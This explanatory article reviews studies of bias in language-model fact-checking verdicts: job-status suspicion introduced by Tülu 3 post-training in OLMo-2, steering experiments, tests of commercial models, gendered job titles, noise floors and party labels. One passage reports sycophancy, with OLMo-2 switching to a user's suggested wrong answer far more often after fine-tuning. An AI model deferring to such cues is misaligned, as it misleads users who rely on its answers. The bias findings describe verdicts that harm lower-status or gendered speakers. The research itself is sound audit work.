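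Two of the families used a training recipe called Tülu 3, which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published with its data and code in *Tülu 3* (2024). The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning on about a million example chats, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o. Preference tuning then trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Developers have applied the recipe to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

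| Model | Base model from | Post-training | Change in job gap, bio | Change in job gap, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 70B | Meta (Llama 3.1) | Tülu 3 | +0.021 | +0.032 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Ai2 | Based on Tülu 3 | +0.023 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Meta (Llama 3.1) | Meta's own | −0.002 | +0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B | Alibaba, Mistral, Google | Each developer's own | +0.003 to +0.012 | −0.015 to +0.014 |

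With the bio, the job gap rose beyond drift only in the two Tülu-trained models. The drift-adjusted interval was +0.007 to +0.036 for Tülu-3 70B and +0.002 to +0.044 for OLMo-2 32B, which passed more narrowly. Gemma failed the positive control on the card, so its figures can't show whether the gap rose.

The most persuasive comparison is between the two 70B models. Both started from the same Llama base, so the Tülu version's greater suspicion must have come from post-training. The two Tülu-trained families also support this argument, because they share most of a post-training recipe but have different bases. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) describes that model's post-training as following Tülu 3 closely, with small changes such as better-checked answers to the synthetic mathematics questions.

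The evidence on Qwen and Mistral is weaker than "no effect" suggests. The estimate for Tülu-3 70B has a margin of about 0.015 either way, so a model from another lab could show +0.012, miss the threshold, and still have a real effect half the size of Tülu's. The results therefore support the conclusion that Meta's recipe and Ai2's differ, but provide much less evidence about whether job-based doubt is unique to Tülu 3.

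The recipe also doesn't always produce the effect. Ai2 post-trained the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2 in much the same way, but the 7B model's job gap changed by +0.011 on one set of claims and −0.007 on another, and the 13B model failed the positive control. An 8B Tülu model was too poor at telling true claims from false ones to be usable. The effect may require a large model as well as the recipe, or it may depend on details that nobody has isolated.

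OLMo-2's results also differed between the two formats. On the card, where a poster is a "service worker", its job gap hardly changed (+0.001), although the Tülu model's rose by more than it did with the bio. If OLMo-2 had acquired a general suspicion of lower-status people, it would probably appear in both formats.

OLMo-2 32B was retested more than any other model. In the first run, on 1,000 claims, training raised the job gap by 0.043. On 792 fresh claims it rose by 0.033, and the interval again excluded zero. The third estimate, +0.023, is the one in the table. It is not fully independent of the first two, because it uses the same 1,792 claims with new profiles. The decline from 0.043 is unsurprising, since AlDahoul and Zaki singled out the 32B model after it showed an effect and the smaller models in its family didn't, and results that are singled out for being large tend to shrink when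 repeated.

AlDahoul and Zaki used the fresh claims to check whether part of the gap could be reasonable deference to expertise, since a physician may well know more than a line cook about a vaccine. Training raised doubt of lower-status posters by 0.034 relative to physicians, 0.035 relative to accountants and 0.031 relative to executives. On claims unrelated to health, the rise was still 0.031. Accountants might know more about taxes and budgets, but that wouldn't explain why the rise was about as large relative to physicians.

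### Noticing a job and using it

Training could have increased the job gap by making the model better at detecting the poster's job, or by changing how the job affected its verdicts while detection stayed the same. AlDahoul and Zaki call these two steps noticing and using, and they examined the internal workings of OLMo-2 32B to find out which had changed.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has an internal state for every position in the text, which is a long list of numbers. The answer comes from the state at the last position. Researchers can record these states, or alter them and let the model continue.

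AlDahoul and Zaki used minimal pairs to record the effect of a job. Each invented poster appeared in four versions that differed only in the job phrase, so education stayed the same. Two versions gave the poster a lower-status job, such as line cook or warehouse lead, and two gave a higher-status job, such as accountant or vice president of a logistics company. They subtracted the model's internal state at the answer position for the higher-status versions from its state for the lower-status versions, then averaged the differences over many posters. The result is a *status direction*, the way the model's state typically moves when the poster's job goes down in status. Its length, which they call its natural size, shows how far the state moves.

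A probe, which is a simple classifier, tested whether the model encodes the speaker's job by trying to recover it from the model's internal state. It succeeded almost perfectly at every stage of training, from the base model to the finished assistant. The status direction didn't get longer with training and still pointed much the same way. In the deep layers, the cosine between the base model's direction and the trained model's was about 0.7, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one.

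A perfect score on such a probe shows little, because the job is written in the prompt, and the probe recovered the poster's star sign just as well. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made the general point in *Amnesic Probing* that finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model relies on it. When they removed properties from a model's internal states, how well a probe could read a property didn't predict how much removing it mattered. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar for judgments of truth in a model instructed to answer deceptively. Deleting components that both a truth probe and the model's own output depended on changed 13% to 27% of the model's True/False answers. Deleting components that only the probe depended on changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

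Showing that the model uses the status direction requires an intervention. AlDahoul and Zaki added the direction to the model's internal state, or subtracted it, and measured how far p moved. They tested this on claims they hadn't used to calculate the direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had earlier used this technique, called *steering*, to test whether a model represents truth along its own direction. The test adds that direction to the internal state for a false statement, such as one that the Spanish word "fruta" means "goat", and checks whether the model then labels the statement true.

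In the base model, a push toward lower status moved answers toward "True", but after training the same kind of push moved them toward "False". The base model already registered the poster's job, but the job's effect on the answer reversed after training.

AlDahoul and Zaki first saw this pattern in an exploratory run on 400 claims. The test they had planned for that run failed, because the status direction's strongest effect at any layer scored 2.79 and the strongest random direction scored 2.81. They noticed the reversal while looking at the layers together. A pattern found this way could easily be an accident, so they wrote down which layers to examine and what they expected to find there, then repeated the procedure on 400 new claims.

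All of the predictions held. In the new run, the job gap was −0.009 in the base model and +0.014 in the finished model, a change of +0.023 (interval +0.018 to +0.028). Pushing the models one natural size along the status direction moved the base model's answers by −0.010 and the finished model's by +0.012. These shifts are close to the job gaps, so this one direction can reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. The controls worked too. Pushing along the direction that separates false claims from true ones had a large effect, and pushing along the star-sign direction had no more effect than pushing along a random one.

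Ai2 releases its models at each stage of post-training, so we can see when the reversal happened. The job gap was already +0.010 after supervised fine-tuning, more than four fifths of the way from the base model's value to the final one. The internal push, averaged over the deepest layers tested, was +0.005 at that stage, +0.009 after preference tuning and +0.011 in the final model. The change in Tülu-3 70B looks more gradual. Its job gap had risen by 0.012 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.016 after preference tuning and 0.021 by the end, so almost half of the increase came after supervised fine-tuning.

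The relation between status and truth inside the model offers a partial explanation. In the base model's deep layers, the status direction points slightly away from the direction for "false", with a cosine of −0.24. This opposition is gone from supervised fine-tuning onward, which fits the loss of leniency well. It is less clear why the model becomes suspicious, since a status direction unrelated to "false" should leave it neutral. Something else in the later layers must be contributing, and AlDahoul and Zaki acknowledge that they tested only one position in the text and only linear directions.

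They also haven't removed the status direction to see whether the job gap disappears, which they name as the next test. A similar method has worked for hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that the rates at which models recommended job applicants for interview differed by up to 12% across races and genders. Neutralising the race and gender directions inside the models typically brought the differences under 1%. Truth verdicts are a different task, but a status direction might respond in the same way.

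Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In both models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, the change came at supervised fine-tuning. So, as with job status, training changed how information inside the model reached the answer. In another study, though, post-training repaired several models' poor answers about whether negated statements were true.

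*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect with a different mechanism. Models were given multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. Among questions that OLMo-2 7B answered correctly without the cue, it switched to the suggested wrong answer 5.3% of the time as a base model and 57.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. In four of the five families tested, the base model rarely switched, and the internal signal associated with switching was three to five times stronger after post-training. A general increase in responsiveness to context might explain that result, but it wouldn't explain the job status result. A more responsive OLMo-2 should have become more lenient toward line cooks, because the base model was already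 lenient toward them.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

If supervised fine-tuning reversed the effect of a job, the cause may lie in the 866,138 example conversations in OLMo-2's fine-tuning data. AlDahoul and Zaki searched them for job words and found lower-status jobs in 0.43% of users' messages and professional jobs in 3.11%. Claims attributed to someone with a named job, as in the experiment, were very rare. There were 57 with a lower-status job and 809 with a professional one, mostly in reading-comprehension exercises. No source of conversations paired mentions of lower-status jobs with doubtful replies.

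Word searches are crude, so they also ran 17,067 of the conversations through the base model. For each one, they measured how strongly the user's message activated the status direction and how far the assistant's reply leaned toward "false". If the training data had taught suspicion by example, the two measures should have risen together. They didn't do so reliably in any source, and the correlation across all sources was slightly negative. The method didn't work well on long conversations, so there could still be a cause in those.

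AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that the cause is probably diffuse. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had much the same difficulty finding the cause of a bias in OLMo 3, a newer Ai2 model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, they asked the model for stories about workers without specifying the workers' gender. The odds that it made the worker a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.1 times by the end of training. Female words outnumbered male ones in the fine-tuning data by only 7.7%, which Gadhia and colleagues judged too little to account for the shift.

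To settle the matter, someone would have to run supervised fine-tuning with and without some suspect portion of the data. That portion could be small. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a training set and changed nothing else, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but became inverted on chat messages. A few thousand examples on one subject can therefore change a model's judgments on another in a way nobody would guess from reading the examples.

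Ai2 put some instruction data, including part of the Tülu 3 collection, into the last phase of OLMo-2's base training. The base model in this before-and-after comparison had therefore already been trained on some of the post-training data. If that data encourages suspicion, the true effect of the recipe might be somewhat larger than the measured one.

### Seven commercial models

Few people use OLMo-2 to check posts. On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki sent the 800 claims from their minimal pairs to seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with four posters per claim and four jobs per poster. Token probabilities weren't available for six of the models, so the researchers asked for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). For GPT-4o, they could calculate p as before. They also asked every model for a one-word verdict.

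| Model | Job gap | 95% interval | Difference in "False" verdicts, points | Positive control on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 | −0.48 | Failed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 | −0.81 | Held |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 | −1.07 | Held |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 | −0.62 | Failed |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 | −0.36 | Held |
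| GPT-4o (probit) | −0.024 | −0.042 to −0.007 | −0.44 | Held |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 | 0.00 | Failed |

None of the seven models doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly lenient toward lower-status posters, by about 0.6 rating points. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o also appeared lenient, but testing seven models may put one or two past the usual threshold by chance, and neither result was significant after correcting for this. GPT-4o's corrected interval only just included zero, reaching +0.0001.

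The companies don't release their base models, so it is impossible to tell whether later training produced this mild leniency or left it in place. But it resembles the behavior of the OLMo-2 base model more than that of the finished one.

The ratings are better evidence here than the one-word verdicts. Every model doubted a claim more when the poster had two earlier false posts, which raised the six models' ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points and GPT-4o's score by 0.69 probit, so the test could detect an influence of the account. On one-word verdicts, this control failed for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's zero in the verdict column is therefore weak evidence that the poster's job has no effect, because its verdicts hardly changed even when the poster had a history of false posts.

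An interval that includes zero can also include an effect worth knowing about. Claude Opus 5's upper limit is +0.14 points, which leaves almost no room for a bias. Gemini's is +0.60. OLMo-2's final job gap of +0.014 probit is about half a percentage point near even odds. Ratings and probabilities are on different scales, but Gemini could probably have a bias as small as OLMo-2's without the test detecting it.

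The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. The Claude and GPT models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, Gemini ran with little of it, and none could search the web. Some models were not very good at the task. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called between 68% and 70% of the true claims false when they saw no account. Gemini did best, averaging 79% accuracy over true and false claims. Search might shrink any job gap, because a model that can look up Connecticut's gambling revenue needs clues about the poster far less. But long reasoning could give a model more opportunity to dwell on who is speaking. The test didn't include Grok, which answers most visibly on X, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have newer models that nobody has tested in this way.

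### Three ways an audit can mislead

Earlier versions of this project produced findings that did not hold up. AlDahoul and Zaki describe the mistakes behind them, each of which could occur in any study of how training changes bias.

The first came from an attempt to be careful. Post-training makes models better at separating true claims from false ones, so their probit scores spread out, and one might expect every gap to widen in proportion. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore multiplied the base model's gap by the improvement in discernment, about 2.5, before subtracting it from the final gap. But suppose a model's job gap is −0.04 before training and −0.03 after. The raw change is only +0.01, while the adjusted change is −0.03 − (2.5 × −0.04), or +0.07. That looks like a strong new bias against lower-status posters, even though the model is still lenient toward them. OLMo-2 7B showed a very similar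 pattern, with a raw change of +0.011 becoming +0.069. The same adjustment made it seem that training had removed a bias about origin when the raw bias had grown. AlDahoul and Zaki now recommend reporting the raw change first and using any rescaled figure only as a secondary check.

Training drift was the second problem. In one case, training changed a model's response to an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour by 0.029, as much as most of the job effects. A study that tested only jobs could have reported a change of that size as a finding about class. The remedy is to include several irrelevant details in the same prompts and require the effect of the detail being studied to stand out from theirs.

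Finally, a model can be unsuitable for this measurement without any visible sign. Five of the eleven models that AlDahoul and Zaki tried failed at least one of their checks. After training, Olmo-3.1 32B, a later Ai2 model, put no more than 3% of its probability on the words "True" and "False". Dividing one tiny number by another still gives a value of p, and the resulting gaps looked quite plausible, but they had nothing to do with how the model would have answered.

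### How much a job matters to a verdict

AlDahoul and Zaki put the effect of training at under one percentage point. Their later estimates support this, since +0.023 probit is about 0.9 points near even odds, but their first two runs on OLMo-2 give about 1.7 and 1.3 points. The gap that remains in the finished model is smaller, at roughly half a point, because part of the change cancelled the base model's leniency. After training, OLMo-2's scores for true and false claims differ by about 1.46 probit, around a hundred times the remaining gap between the cook and the accountant.

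In OLMo-2 32B, about 2% of pairs got different True/False verdicts for the lower-status and higher-status poster at every stage of training. Out of 1,000 pairs, the base model favoured the lower-status poster in roughly 14 or 15 and the higher-status poster in 5 or 6. After post-training, there were about 10 in each direction. An audit of only the True/False answers would correctly conclude that post-training had made those answers fairer. The new suspicion shows up only in the probabilities, where it is too slight to have a detectable directional effect on the verdicts.

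Even the 2% isn't all due to class. The verdict on a claim at 50.1% can flip when almost any word in the prompt changes. When AlDahoul and Zaki sent the Claude models the same verdict prompts twice, 3% to 4% of the answers changed.

Small effects can matter at scale. If a model with OLMo-2's flip rate had handled all 1.67 million requests in *@Grok Is This True?*, and every poster had listed a job, some 33,000 verdicts would have depended on whether that job was lower- or higher-status. About as many would have favoured the cook as the accountant, so the effect would be far from systematic discrimination, though individual cooks could still get an undeserved "False". A platform that ranked or hid posts by the model's probability, rather than its verdict, would consistently disadvantage lower-status accounts, because every one of their posts would get half a point of extra doubt.

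## Gendered job titles: counting how often verdicts flip

AlDahoul and Zaki found that training changed the effect of a poster's job by about one percentage point. Using the same archive of PolitiFact claims, Chalehchaleh and colleagues reported that between 9.79% and 35.13% of statements got inconsistent verdicts when only the gender in the speaker's job title changed. Much of the difference arises because Chalehchaleh and colleagues counted every change of verdict, whatever caused it.

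### Three forms of each job title

The researchers started with the 9,223 LIAR statements that list a job for the speaker. A language model drafted neutral, male and female forms of each title, and the researchers checked every one by hand. "Congress Member" became "Congressman" and "Congresswoman". They added a word where English has no such pair, as in "Male Artist" and "Female Artist". They dropped groups, entries that weren't people, and anything that gave away the speaker's gender or identity. This left 8,243 statements. After merging PolitiFact's six ratings into two, they counted 4,805 as true and 3,438 as false. They kept half-truths and first-person claims, both of which AlDahoul and Zaki left out.

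Six models judged every statement in all three forms. Five were small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompt contained only the job title, the statement and an instruction to answer with one word, TRUE or FALSE. Each model judged the whole set five times at its default settings, with a different random seed each time.

Using the same statements for men and women is a strength, because giving each group different material can produce misleading results. In a test of hiring decisions in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points relative to others. But the applications differed between groups, and the effect shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared equivalent ones.

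### The measures, on ten invented claims

| Claim | Correct answer | Neutral title | Male title | Female title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | False | False |
| 2 | False | False | False | False |
| 3 | False | False | False | True |
| 4 | True | False | False | True |
| 5 | True | True | False | True |
| 6 | False | True | True | False |
| 7 | False | False | True | True |
| 8 | True | True | True | True |
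| 9 | True | True | True | True |
| 10 | True | True | True | True |

- The flip rate between the male and female titles is 40%, because the verdict changes on claims 3, 4, 5 and 6.
- A *directional flip rate* counts changes one way only. Three claims are "False" for the man and "True" for the woman (30%), and one is the reverse (10%).
- The share of claims with any disagreement across the three titles is 50%, from claims 3 to 7. Chalehchaleh and colleagues call this the Gender-Cue Sensitivity Index, and it is the source of their 9.79% to 35.13%.
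- The gap in "False" labels is 20 points, because the man gets five and the woman three. Fairness researchers call this the *demographic parity* difference.

The gap always equals one directional flip rate minus the other, here 30 − 10. The share with any disagreement is half the sum of the three pairwise flip rates, here (40 + 20 + 40) / 2. There are only two possible labels, so whenever the three titles disagree, one differs from both of the others, and two of the three pairs flip. If all three pairs flip equally often, that share is one and a half times the flip rate for a single pair.

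Two other measures use the correct answers. *Equal opportunity* compares how often the model catches false claims. In the table, it catches three out of five for both the man and the woman, so there is no gap. *Equalized odds* also compares how often the model wrongly labels true claims "False", and takes the larger of the two gaps. The model makes this mistake for the man on claims 4 and 5 and never for the woman, a gap of 40 points. The invented model is therefore unfair to men who tell the truth, and someone looking only at equal opportunity would miss this.

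### Many flips and small gaps

Llama-3.2 3B, the smallest model, gave inconsistent verdicts most often, on 35.13% of statements, and Qwen-3 14B least often, on 9.79%. Verdicts flipped between male and female job titles least often for GPT-4.1 Mini (6.5%) and most often for Llama-3.2 3B (23.6%).

The gaps in "False" labels were much smaller. The table gives them in percentage points. A plus sign means the model labeled statements from the first-named group "False" more often, and a dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

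| Model | Men against women | Men against neutral | Women against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | +2.3 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +2.3 | +2.6 | – |
| Llama-3.2 3B | +2.2 | – | −2.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.8 | −1.0 | – |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.7 | −1.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | – | – | – |

Three models labelled claims "False" more often when the speaker was a man, and two did so slightly more often when the speaker was a woman. The largest gap was 2.3 percentage points, or about 190 of the 8,243 statements. No model's equalized-odds gap exceeded 2.81 points. GPT-4.1 Mini labelled men's claims "False" 0.29 points more often than women's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

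The neutral titles help to separate harshness from leniency. Llama-3.1 8B was harsh on men and treated women much like speakers of unstated gender, whereas Llama-3.2 3B was lenient to women. (A neutral title isn't quite a blind condition, since the model still sees the job.)

Most of the flips cancelled out. In Llama-3.2 3B, the verdict changed from "False" for the man to "True" for the woman on about 12.9% of statements, and changed the other way on 10.7%.

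### How many verdicts would have flipped anyway

The flip rates that Chalehchaleh and colleagues report don't establish their claim that nearly one in four statements can receive different labels "based solely on gender cues".

A hypothetical model could ignore both the speaker and the claim, answering "True" at random 90% of the time and "False" otherwise. Two runs of this model would disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Three runs would all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, so they would disagree 27% of the time. If the three runs were labelled "neutral", "male" and "female", the model would appear to have a gender sensitivity of 27%, worse than that of at least three of the six real models.

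Real models don't answer like that, but a more plausible example gives the same result. If a model always gives the same verdict on 64% of claims and picks between two verdicts with equal probability on the other 36%, two runs will disagree on half of that 36% on average, or 18% of all claims. Three runs will fail to all agree on three quarters of it, or 27% of all claims.

Chalehchaleh and colleagues don't report a noise floor from repeating the same prompt, although their five runs should contain the data for one. They do report how much each flip rate varied from run to run, but this is a different quantity. With 8,243 statements, the random model's flip rate would be close to 18% every time, typically within half a point, so the total can have narrow error bars even if the verdicts are pure noise.

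It is not difficult to report a baseline for how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave models 84 misleading scientific claims, ran each prompt three times and reported the share of claims that got the same verdict every time. For Claude Opus 4.7, with a detailed prompt, the share was 100%. The model also failed to label most of the claims incorrect, so very consistent verdicts can still be mostly wrong.

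*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how high a noise floor might be. It tested six models on decisions about invented patients, such as whether to admit them to hospital. Even when nothing in the prompt changed, between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of decisions differed. The figure was 21.5% for Llama-3.1 8B, which is also in the gender study. The models made these medical decisions in several steps, on only sixteen cases, so the numbers don't carry over to truth verdicts. But noise on that scale could account for even the highest flip rate that Chalehchaleh and colleagues found.

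Llama-3.2 3B's results look a lot like noise. Changing a neutral title to a male one flipped 23.1% of its verdicts, with no detectable change in how often the verdict was "False". Changing a male title to a female one flipped 23.6%. The two rates would be unlikely to be so close if gender caused most of these flips.

A missing baseline cuts both ways, since a real effect of gender can also hide among the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for one claim and a yes-or-no answer,

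expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two prompts + (change in probability)²

Suppose a model labels a claim "False" 45% of the time when it is attributed to a man and 55% of the time when it is attributed to a woman. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 49.5% of the time, which is the noise floor. A run with the man and a run with the woman will disagree 50.5% of the time. The ten-point bias raises the flip rate by only one point, a difference few experiments could detect. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor therefore doesn't rule out bias.

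### Changing the words without changing the meaning

Switching off the randomness solves only part of the problem. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models they ran on their own computer gave the same verdict every time, but a model hosted by an outside company did not. Even without randomness, an unimportant change in wording can change a model's verdict.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers, while rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed a benchmark in which earlier researchers had edited patients' gender and style of writing. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect of the edit exceeded the noise from repeating the same prompt, but in only two of those did it also exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Longer edits flipped more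 answers, so the paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit being tested.

A suitable comparison for "Male Judge" might be "Left-Handed Judge", which also adds an unusual and irrelevant description. The star signs in AlDahoul and Zaki's profiles serve as a similar comparison.

GPT-4.1 Mini's verdict for the neutral title was the odd one out in 7.42% of statements, compared with 3.01% for the male title and 3.47% for the female. If the verdicts differed only because of random noise that affected all three titles equally, these shares should be about equal. With over 8,000 statements, the excess is far too large to be luck, so GPT-4.1 Mini clearly reacts to the title. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it more consistent once a prompt mentions gender. It may also be that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" resemble each other more than either resembles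 "Judge". If "Left-Handed Judge" got different verdicts from "Judge" just as often as the gendered titles do, gender would probably have little to do with the result.

### Why the gaps are better evidence

Random changes are equally likely to go in either direction, so over thousands of statements they should nearly cancel. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend *McNemar's test*, which uses only the statements whose verdicts flipped to test whether the flips split evenly between the two directions. It works with a single run and without knowing the noise floor.

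In one run of Llama-3.2 3B, roughly 1,945 statements would flip between the male and female titles. If the flips were due to chance, the number in each direction would typically differ by about 44, the square root of 1,945. The observed gap of 2.2 points is about 181 statements, which chance alone would hardly ever produce.

The same calculation gives weaker support to the claim that Phi-4 14B judges women's statements true less often. Its verdict flipped on about 1,100 statements, with roughly 61 more flips in one direction than the other, where chance would typically give a difference of 33. This is weak evidence from one run, although Chalehchaleh and colleagues could detect the effect by combining five. For GPT-4.1 Mini the difference is about 24 and chance would give 23, so there is no sign of a directional effect.

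Still, the gap is an average, so opposite biases could cancel out. If a model more often rejected women's claims about military spending and men's claims about childcare, the gap could be zero. Testing for this requires repeated runs of each claim in each form, which Chalehchaleh and colleagues already have.

Counting True/False verdicts can also miss small shifts, as it did with OLMo-2's job gap. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. But for the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. Choosing an occupation is a different task from judging a claim, but a similar shift could exist in GPT-4.1 Mini's probabilities without changing its verdicts.

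A directional effect does not prove that the speaker's gender was the cause either. Writers seldom specify that a judge is male, and a model may associate the phrase "Male Judge" with particular kinds of text. Four of the five models with significant gaps treated the male titles differently from the neutral ones. Comparing ordinary pairs, such as "Congressman" and "Congresswoman", with the artificial ones would show whether the odd phrasing matters.

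Young and Matthews (2026) use a better design in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, though they study pain ratings and opioid decisions rather than truth verdicts. They compared patients using the same case and random seed, and reported the noise floor alongside the results. When they used names to signal identity, they used several for each group so that a reaction to one name wouldn't be mistaken for a reaction to the group. In their larger study, which covered 17 models in various configurations, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They don't conclude that the models are unbiased, and their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, which would matter a great deal to patients.

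### Who is the "Former Female President"?

Chalehchaleh and colleagues illustrate their findings with four statements on which GPT-4.1 Mini changed its verdict. Each verdict is the majority over five runs, and PolitiFact rated all four statements false.

| Statement | Neutral title | Male title | Female title |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled." (U.S. Representative) | False | False | True |
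| "Everything I have said (on the campaign trail) has been factually accurate." (Former President) | False | False | True |
| "Illegal immigration costs state taxpayers over $3 billion every year." (Assembly Member) | False | True | False |
| "President Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves." (Judge) | False | True | False |

Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who had left the House a year earlier, said he was muzzled. Selby (2014), in *Law didn’t muzzle or censor Ron Paul for cooling-off year*, explains that federal rules barred him from lobbying his former colleagues but not from speaking in public. He gave television interviews and helped start an online channel. This is good evidence against Paul's claim, but it doesn't bear on a "Female U.S. Representative", who must be someone else.

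The former president was Bill Clinton, campaigning for his wife in 2008. Holan (2008), in *Clinton distorted Obama’s position*, rated his statement False because he had misrepresented Barack Obama's position on Iraq and remarks about Ronald Reagan. The United States has never had a female president, so "Former Female President" has to mean the leader of another country, the head of some organisation, or nobody. The edited title therefore no longer refers to Clinton, and the model has no record of the new speaker's campaign to check. Even the neutral title implies a man here, because every former American president is a man.

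Changing the title affects the immigration claim less. The speaker was a woman, New Jersey Assemblywoman Alison Littell McHose. Shinske (2011), in *Assemblywoman McHose says illegal immigration costs New Jersey taxpayers*, traced her figure to a $3.47 billion estimate by a group opposed to illegal immigration. Experts told Shinske that nobody had an accurate way to measure the cost, and PolitiFact rated the claim False. The prompt leaves out the state, so a model is largely guessing and its verdict flips easily.

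Only the Lincoln claim makes a clean minimal pair, because its truth doesn't depend on who says it. Andrew Napolitano, a former judge, made the claim on *The Daily Show*, and Greenberg (2014), in *Napolitano*, could find no historian who knew of the attempt it describes. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted the claim from the male judge but not from the female one, as a biased model might. But if it were equally likely to accept or reject the claim whatever the title, the majority verdicts for the three titles would disagree three times out of four by chance. Running each of the three prompts a few hundred times would show whether the model accepts the claim more often from a male judge.

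## Party: labels on fact-checked claims and posts on X

Democrats and Republicans talk about different subjects and attack different people, so a model can often guess a speaker's party from the claim alone. It may also reject more claims from one party because more of them are false. An experiment on party therefore has to keep the claim fixed, as Chalehchaleh and colleagues did for gender. Few experiments on truth verdicts do this. X provides far more data, but every post there comes with its real author, so it is hard to separate the effect of the author's party from that of the post's content.

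### Adding the party to PolitiFact claims

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) mainly studied whether models exaggerate the differences between the parties. One question used a seven-point scale from government health insurance to private insurance. Republican voters placed themselves at 4.9 on average, but GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9. This question measures political positions, not truth verdicts, but in an appendix they also tested whether party information affects fact-checking.

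The study used 3,547 LIAR statements labelled true or false, 2,107 from Republicans and 1,440 from Democrats. By PolitiFact's ratings, 62% of the Republicans' statements were false, compared with 44% of the Democrats'. Four models judged the statements in four forms: alone, with the speaker, with the speaker's party, and with both. The table gives percentages for three of the models, with Democrats' statements first and Republicans' second.

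| | Statement alone | With speaker | With party | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 62.5 / 65.8 | 61.1 / 63.2 | 60.9 / 58.9 | 61.0 / 60.6 |
| GPT-3.5, false positives | 12.9 / 15.8 | 15.1 / 18.3 | 19.2 / 25.5 | 17.4 / 22.4 |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 63.2 / 70.7 | 68.3 / 72.1 | 66.1 / 71.9 | 67.2 / 71.9 |
| GPT-4, false positives | 6.3 / 5.7 | 15.1 / 14.7 | 11.9 / 10.7 | 13.9 / 12.6 |
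| Gemini, accuracy | 60.3 / 63.6 | 62.6 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 62.7 | 62.6 / 61.0 |
| Gemini, false positives | 22.0 / 21.5 | 27.9 / 25.8 | 22.9 / 23.5 | 26.7 / 27.2 |

A false positive is a false statement that the model called true. (The party figures add up to the overall ones only if false positives are a share of all the statements a model answered, and not just of the false ones.)

With the party label, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about seven points on Republicans' statements and by less than two on Democrats'. The larger drop doesn't seem to reflect a bias against Republicans, because GPT-3.5 rated many more of their false statements as true with the label than without it.

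The two measures together show how often each model answered "true". Of the Republicans' statements, 61.7% were false. When GPT-3.5 saw the statement alone, it wrongly called 15.8% of all the Republicans' statements true, so it must have correctly called 45.9% false. It was right on 65.8% overall, so it correctly called 19.9% true. Wrong and right "true" answers therefore add up to 35.7%. The same calculation gives the following percentages for the other models. Those for GPT-4 and Gemini are approximate because both left some statements unanswered.

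| Rated true | Democrats, alone | Democrats, with party | Republicans, alone | Republicans, with party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44.3 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4 | 31.8 | 45.9 | 20.4 | 31.6 |
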